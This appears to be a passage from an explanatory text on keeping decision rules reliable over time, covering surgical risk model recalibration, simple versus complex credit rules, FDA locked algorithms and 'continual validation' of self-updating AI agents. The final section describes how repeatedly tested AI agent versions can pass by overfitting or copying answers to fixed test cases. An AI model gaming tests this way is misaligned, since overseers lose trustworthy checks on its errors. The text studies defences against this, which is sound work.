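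The argument from total cost also doesn't settle whether a hospital may deny some women a useful score to benefit later patients. The objection to withholding a score that prevents deaths is as strong as the objection to withholding sepsis alerts at random. A hospital can instead try to model the effect of each treatment, but it then needs good records of who received which treatment and why.

### Ten years of surgical risk models

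An update can restore a rule's overall performance without restoring it for every group. Davis and colleagues studied this using data on 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

One copy of each model stayed locked. For the other, a monitor tracked calibration across all patients and triggered an update when calibration deteriorated. The researchers then used a statistical test to select the mildest adequate correction: no change, a new value of a, new values of a and b, or a more flexible curve. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

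Updating restored accuracy and calibration for readmission. For the other two outcomes, it stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy. Davis and colleagues also compared the models' performance between women and men, and between Black and White patients, with mixed results.

| Gap between groups | Locked model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy for readmission | Widened | Close to its original size |
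| Women and men, accuracy for death | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy for pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Black and White patients, accuracy for pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
| Women and men, calibration for pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the locked model in later years |

The last gap narrowed in the locked model because calibration worsened for men while staying stable for women, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Updating then helped men more, and the original gap remained.

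A single correction for everyone cannot fix faults that differ between groups. In an invented example, patients who score 10% have a true risk of 14% if they are men and 10% if they are women. If 91% of these patients are men, recalibration moves the score to about 13.6% for everyone. This is nearly right for the men but too high for the women, whose original score was correct. About 91% of the operations in the study were on men, so men dominated the data used to guide each update.

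The choice of measure also matters, because higher accuracy for a group doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves that group better. At the start, all three models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the pneumonia model's sensitivity was about 18 points lower for women.

Updating also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its original level, whereas the locked model's sensitivity had risen. This may be the same effect as in the bank's threshold correction. Readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations, so corrected scores would be lower and fewer patients would reach the fixed cut-off.

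The study was exploratory and did not adjust for its many comparisons, though it used a strict significance threshold. It tested recalibration for the whole population, so it does not show what retraining or separate corrections for each group would have achieved.

### The case for leaving a rule alone

People can learn how a fixed rule works, plan around it and contest its decisions. If a lender adjusts its threshold every month, identical applicants may get different answers in different months, and the lender may have replaced the rule by the time someone appeals. Liley and colleagues note that people generally trust a model more if it appears stable.

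But a rule's effect can change while its wording stays the same. After fraud halved, the locked rule stopped payments with a true risk of 5.2%, although the bank had approved a threshold of 10%. A customer who contests a decision needs to know whether the rule still works as the bank claims, and the bank can answer only if it has re-checked the rule. If the bank finds a fault, it can announce the new version in advance and keep the old one on file for appeals.

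Simple rules may also last longer than finely tuned ones. Hand argues that simple methods capture the large, lasting patterns in the data, while sophisticated ones gain their extra accuracy from details that are more likely to change (*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, 2006). In ten randomly selected data sets, a simple linear method achieved at least 85% of the best known method's improvement over always guessing the most common class.

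Hand tested how long such an advantage lasts, using personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers and applied both to later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank could not have known all the outcomes it needed to build the tree until about then, so the tree would have lost its advantage just as it came into use.

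This evidence comes from one data set and one kind of tree, and newer methods may do better. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that overpraised methods can still represent important progress. Hand accepted this in his *Rejoinder* and agreed that a sophisticated method had done well at reading handwritten postcodes, where he supposed the data change little. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supported the case for simple rules but described a way to compare rules when nobody knows the future class ratio or how serious each kind of error will be, which means small differences between rules can be meaningful.

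Hand's evidence is a better argument for starting with a simple rule than for leaving any rule unchecked. In the same loan data, the error rate of an unchanged rule rose over time, and Hand reports that lenders updated their rules every few months for this reason. He also quotes a practitioner's advice not to let any one variable dominate a model. Lee's results support this, since the models that depended most on a single input tended to lose the most coverage.

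Small samples are another reason to leave a rule alone. The bank's monthly audit of 1,000 payments normally finds about two frauds, but by chance it finds four or more in about 15% of months. If the bank adjusted the rule each time misses seemed to have doubled, it would change a sound rule nearly twice a year. Results for small groups are even noisier. In the surgical study, the initial difference between women and men in the mortality model's sensitivity was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22.5 to 21.5. The bank can guard against such mistakes by setting the sample size and pass mark in advance. When the evidence is unclear, it can collect more labels before changing the rule.

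Any change can also introduce a new fault. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* cites a test in which replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 in an agent that tests hypotheses raised the agent's rate of false positive conclusions from 8.2% to 78%. This is a good reason to test every new version and to keep the old one if the new one fails. It gives little reason to avoid re-checking the old one, because if the old rule passes, its owner can renew the approval and leave the rule unchanged.

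### Locked medical algorithms since 2019

Regulators have used locking to protect patients from untested changes. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic and colleagues argued that focusing on whether an algorithm is locked or adaptive overlooks the main risks, which come from concept drift, covariate shift and unstable models. A locked algorithm can suffer from all three. They proposed that regulators and developers work together to monitor continuously how the systems perform as their environments change, and the abstract recommends relying less on advance plans for changing an algorithm.

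Regulation has since made planned changes easier. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve the change control plans described earlier.

Even so, updates appear to be rare. *Regulating AI Adaptation* found that developers had reported retraining less than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices. Some developers may not have reported updates, and some devices may not have needed one, but most apparently still run their original model. Easier updates also carry a risk if developers retrain on outcomes that their own models have altered. Liley and colleagues warned that this could make the FDA's proposed approach seriously flawed.

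### Why repeated testing eventually passes a bad version

Every test has some chance of passing a bad version. If that chance is η and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of G bad versions passes is

1 − (1 − η)^G.

The bank set its pass mark so that a rule with 60% sensitivity would pass at most 5% of the time. At that rate (η = 5%), the chance that at least one bad version passes is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50.

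Reusing the same test cases makes this worse, because developers adjust later versions to the earlier results. In an extreme case, a version could copy the correct decision for every test case and approve everything else. It would pass the test and then approve every new case it should reject.

*Lifetime-valid decisions* proposes a method called continual validation for AI agents that keep changing. It limits the Type I error rate, which is how often the agent claims an effect when none exists. For the drug agent described earlier, a Type I error is declaring two products equivalent when they are not.

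A validator freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is always "no". It counts the wrong answers and calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate. The version goes into use only if this limit is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario.

Each test is stricter than the one before, as in Lonkar's gate. This limits the chance of ever approving a version with an error rate above 4.52% to at most 0.5%, however many updates anyone proposes. The error rate of each decision then stays within 5%, because 4.52% + 0.5% × 95.48% is about 5%.

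The researchers tested the method on the drug agent and on an agent that decides whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update per round for ten rounds, and the researchers did 20 runs for each method. The table shows the share of runs in which a version with an error rate above 5% ever went into use.

| Condition for using a new version | Drug agent | App agent |
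|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Detects more real effects than the current version | 100% | 95% |
| Passes a fixed set of test cases | 20% | 0% |
| Belongs to a list of settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The improvement test in the second row was no safer than no test, because an agent that says "yes" more often detects more real effects but also makes more false claims. With this test, the app agent's error rate reached 81.7% in the worst run. Under continual validation, the highest error rates were 4.5% for the drug agent and 4.4% for the app agent.

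Continual validation also allowed the rules to improve. The final versions had 82% and 96% of the power, or ability to detect real effects, that the researchers obtained by selecting updates with knowledge of their estimated error rates. Rules chosen from the list of settings tested in advance reached only 52% and 80%, because the list could not include new ideas. In one run, the app agent's developer proposed checking the data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the developer proposed allowing an early launch only on very strong evidence, and that version passed.

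Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the 0.5% limit depends on the mathematical proof, which covers only the simulated scenarios. When the researchers tested the drug agent's approved versions in 690 other scenarios, the error rate exceeded 5% in 24 of them, by at most 0.8 percentage points.

The bank cannot simulate types of fraud that don't exist yet, so it would have to test each new version of its rule on newly labelled payments. Each test takes 3,000 random payments, so the bank can run only a few a year, and a stricter pass mark for later versions would require even more labels. The bank should save those tests for versions that fix a known fault.
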